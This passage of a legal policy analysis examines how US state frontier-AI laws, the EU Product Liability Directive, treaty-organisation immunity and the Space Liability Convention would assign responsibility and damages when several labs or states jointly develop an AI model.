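The EU's definition depends on who releases a model under their own name, while these three depend on who trained it. In New York, a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lab B would therefore probably not count as one if it only rented out chips. It would have a weaker case for exclusion if its engineers also ran the training.

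A small difference in wording between state laws could matter when one lab continues training another's model. Suppose lab A trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lab C adds 35%, or 2.8 × 10²⁵. All three states add the original run to later retraining, so the finished model, at 1.08 × 10²⁶, is over the limit. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must have used enough compute to reach the limit, and neither lab did so alone. On a literal reading, this would be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report an accident with it. A regulator could argue that A's compute counts as C's because C built on A's model. That argument is easier to make in Illinois, where legislators left out the words about how much compute the developer itself used.

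If A and C had agreed to build the model together, New York and Illinois could treat them as a single developer, because their laws define a "person" to include a joint venture or a group "acting in concert". The definition doesn't settle which of them would pay a fine. It could also affect when the 72-hour reporting deadline starts. If B notices a problem on Monday and tells A on Friday, a regulator might argue that the whole group knew on Monday and that the deadline has already passed.

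Government projects mostly fall outside New York's and Illinois's definitions of a developer, which list only nongovernmental groups. A treaty laboratory like MAGIC would probably not be a developer in either state, though a company that trained models for it under contract could be. New York's legislators also exempted academic research at the state's accredited universities, as well as Empire AI, a consortium whose members share computing power for research.

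### A joint venture with no revenue of its own

Suppose five leading labs, each with $20 billion in annual revenue, set up a joint venture that trains one very large model and sells nothing in its first year. The venture is a frontier developer, but it counts as a large frontier developer only if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. If one lab owned 60% of the venture, it would almost certainly be an affiliate, and the lab's $20 billion would count. If two labs owned half each, the answer would be less clear, because none of the three acts lists "control" among its definitions. If five labs owned 20% each, probably none would control the venture, so it could legally be a small developer while training the most capable model in the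 world.

The venture would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. But it could avoid publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks or sending the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. In Illinois it would also avoid the yearly audit. New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers, so New York would have little means of punishing the venture for violating its remaining duties.

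Regulators could reply that the five labs are a group acting in concert, with combined revenue of $100 billion, or that each lab "initiated" the training and is a frontier developer in its own right. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. These arguments would probably succeed against an obvious attempt to avoid the rules, but are less certain to work against a genuine venture with its own managers and staff.

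New York's earlier test for a large developer suited joint ventures better. The version its governor signed in December 2025 was based on spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March 2026 amendment replaced this with a revenue test. A revenue test spares small companies, but a joint venture needs compute, not revenue, to train a leading model. Legislators could keep the revenue test and also count the revenue of anyone who owns, say, a tenth of the developer. New York already requires private companies to disclose owners of 5% or more, but only once they are large developers.

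### Who pays when several partners are at fault

None of this compensates an injured person. California's law does not impose liability for downstream harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's act does not let individuals sue over a violation, and a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In 2026 Meta attributed a test incident to a partner's misconfiguration, a small example of how responsibility can be divided between organisations.

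The child who received the wrong dose in the hospital puzzle would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. There, the problem of many hands becomes a dispute over who pays. Suppose a court puts her losses at $10 million and finds Lab A 50% at fault, Lab C 40% and Lab B 10%. She settles her claim against the government separately, because governments limit the cases people can bring against them.

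If liability is "several", each lab owes only its own share. A pays $5 million, C $4 million and B $1 million. If C has gone bankrupt, the child loses $4 million. If liability is "joint and several", she can collect the full $10 million from any of the three, and whoever pays can then claim the others' shares from them. If C is bankrupt, A and B must cover its share. If they split it in proportion to their own fault, A pays about $8.3 million in total and B about $1.7 million.

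Many American states have adopted a compromise. Suppose the child's losses are $4 million in medical care, $2 million in lost earnings and $4 million for pain and suffering, and Lab B was 10% at fault. The table shows the most she could normally collect from Lab B, though each state has exceptions.

| Rule | What B may have to pay in full | Most she could collect from B |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Nothing beyond its share | $1 million |
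| Illinois, for a defendant less than 25% at fault | Medical care | $4.6 million |
| California, and New York for a defendant no more than 50% at fault | Medical care and lost earnings | $6.4 million |
| Full joint and several liability | Everything | $10 million |

Critics object that joint and several liability lets a claimant pursue the richest defendant, however small its mistake. That objection is fair when strangers happen to cause the same accident, but weaker for a joint AI project, whose members choose one another and can agree beforehand on insurance, inspections and how to divide any damages. A supplier that might have to pay all the damages would also have good reason to demand a say in the project. Lab B might insist on the right to stop the training run when it saw odd results, instead of keeping quiet about them.

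### The EU's new rules on defective products

In the EU, makers of the same defective product have been jointly and severally liable since a 1985 directive. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, keeps that rule and counts many more parties as makers. It covers products that reach the market after that date.

Software now counts as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or markets it under their own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable. If Lab C sells the hospital system and the defect is in Lab A's model, the child could claim the full amount from either lab. She would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that either lab had been careless.

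Lab B's liability depends on what its computers do. Chips that only trained the model are probably not a component of the product, because training is over before the product exists. If B's cloud also runs the finished system, and the system can't work without it, B may count as the supplier of a connected service and become liable for defects in that service.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer too. The test is how the change affects the product's purpose and risks, regardless of the compute used. A lab that used 2% of the original compute to turn a general chatbot into an adviser on drug doses would not become a provider under the AI Act's one-third rule, but it could well count as a manufacturer if a patient sued. This seems a better test for compensation, though companies will find it harder to predict whether they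 meet it.

Legislators also made it easier for claimants to overcome secrecy. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Partners who kept no record of who did what would therefore weaken their own defence.

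Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a bank that lost money through a faulty model would need another kind of claim. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity, which might cover a volunteer project like BLOOM. A company that built a model supplied this way into a paid product would itself be liable for the model's defects.

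### When the builder is a treaty organisation

People harmed by a treaty organisation may not be able to sue it. Governments usually give these organisations immunity from national courts so that the host country can't control them through its judges. Without immunity, a court in Singapore could order MAGIC to hand over its model weights as evidence.

The leading European case on this immunity concerned two computer specialists, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, whom private companies had placed at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Germany. They asked German courts to recognise them as the agency's employees, but the courts refused to hear the case because the agency was immune. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that the refusal had not violated their right to a court. It gave weight to whether they had "reasonable alternative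 means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board, and perhaps claimed damages from the companies that had hired them out.

A treaty laboratory in Europe would therefore be wise to set up its own tribunal, open to outsiders as well as staff, though the judgment may not require it to. In 2013 the same court upheld the United Nations' immunity from a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had nowhere else to bring it.

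Suing the member states may not help either. More than twenty governments belonged to the International Tin Council, a London-based body that bought and sold tin to try to keep its price steady. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the members, including Britain. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council was a legal person separate from its members and that the members were not liable for its debts. The governments eventually paid a settlement much smaller than the debts.

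Those creditors were professionals who had chosen to do business with the council and could have asked for guarantees. A patient whose hospital uses a treaty body's model did not choose to deal with that body, so the case for making member states pay is stronger.

Some legal forms would avoid much of this problem. The Centre for Future Generations wants its European lab to be a Joint Undertaking, and people harmed by such EU bodies can bring claims before the EU's Court of Justice. Founders who choose a treaty organisation have to specify in the treaty who is legally responsible.

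Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" contains no clause on liability or immunity. The project would own its models and everything its contractors invented, so it would probably be the provider under the EU's definition, since it had the models developed. Members would share the profits in proportion to their investment, but the draft has no rule for sharing losses. If the founders later gave the project immunity, injured people would have to sue the company that did the work, such as Anthropic. The company would probably refuse the contract unless the project promised to cover such claims.

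A simple remedy would be to divide losses as the draft divides equity. Countries in good standing, which get 10% without paying for it or voting on releases, should not have to contribute. If the project caused $90 billion of damage and investors had bought all the remaining equity, the United States would owe $52 billion, the other eight founders $15 billion between them, and later members $23 billion. Companies that had invested might object to unlimited liability for decisions they couldn't vote on, so the founders would probably have to cap what those companies owed.

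### Could the rules for satellites work for AI?

Governments accepted much more responsibility for objects they send into space. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching state" must pay for any damage its object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was careless. States that launch something together are jointly and severally liable, so the injured country can claim the full amount from any one of them, which then has to recover the others' shares.

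The convention also deals with the Tin Council's problem. An international organisation can accept its rules, as the European Space Agency has done. If the organisation doesn't pay compensation within six months, the injured country can claim from any member state that has joined the convention. An AI treaty could copy this provision almost word for word. It would give outsiders the guarantee that the tin traders lacked, and give members a strong reason to supervise the project.

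The definition of a launching state is harder to transfer. It has four parts, and a state needs to meet only one.

| A launching state is one that... | Closest equivalent for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Launches the object | A state whose own staff train or release the model | Private companies do most of this work |
| Procures the launch | A state that commissions or pays for the model | A small research grant might count |
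| Provides the territory | A state where the data centre stands | One run can use several countries, and a host may know nothing about it |
| Provides the facility | A state that owns the supercomputer | The owner may have no say over the model |

Applied literally, this would make France liable for BLOOM on several grounds, since a public grant paid for the compute and the model was trained on a public supercomputer on French soil. Yet French officials did not choose the data or decide how people would use the weights. If every country with a data centre faced the same risk, many would ban large training runs or demand to inspect them. Some people would welcome such restrictions, but liability law would be an odd way to introduce them.

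A satellite also remains one object after launch, and investigators can usually trace its wreckage to that launch. But people can copy a model's published weights thousands of times, retrain them and run them in countries that had no part in the project. If the original states were liable forever, they would have to pay for changes they could neither see nor prevent, but ending all their liability at release would excuse them even when they published a model they knew to be dangerous.

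A workable treaty could define a responsible state more narrowly, as one that commissioned the model or had a vote on its release. For published weights, the state's liability could cover harms it should have foreseen at the time. Hosting a data centre would count only if the host could stop the run. All nine founders in Forethought's plan would qualify, because each would help govern the project and could use a switch to shut down its data centres. Countries that shared in the profits but had no vote would not qualify.

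Joint liability might still deter the smaller founders. The eight countries other than the United States would each hold less than 2% of the equity on average, but New Zealand could receive a claim for all the damage from a disaster. It could recover most of that money only if the United States agreed to pay. The founders could solve this by paying into a common fund in advance and limiting each country's liability beyond the fund to a multiple of its share.

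Claims under the space convention go from one government to another, which makes them slow and political. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and accepted C$3 million in 1981. If talks fail, either government can ask for a commission to decide the claim, but the decision is binding only if both have agreed to that. The convention doesn't cover damage to a launching state's own citizens. If an AI treaty copied that exclusion, an American patient harmed by a project mostly owned by the United States would have no claim under the treaty and would need a US court willing to hear the case.
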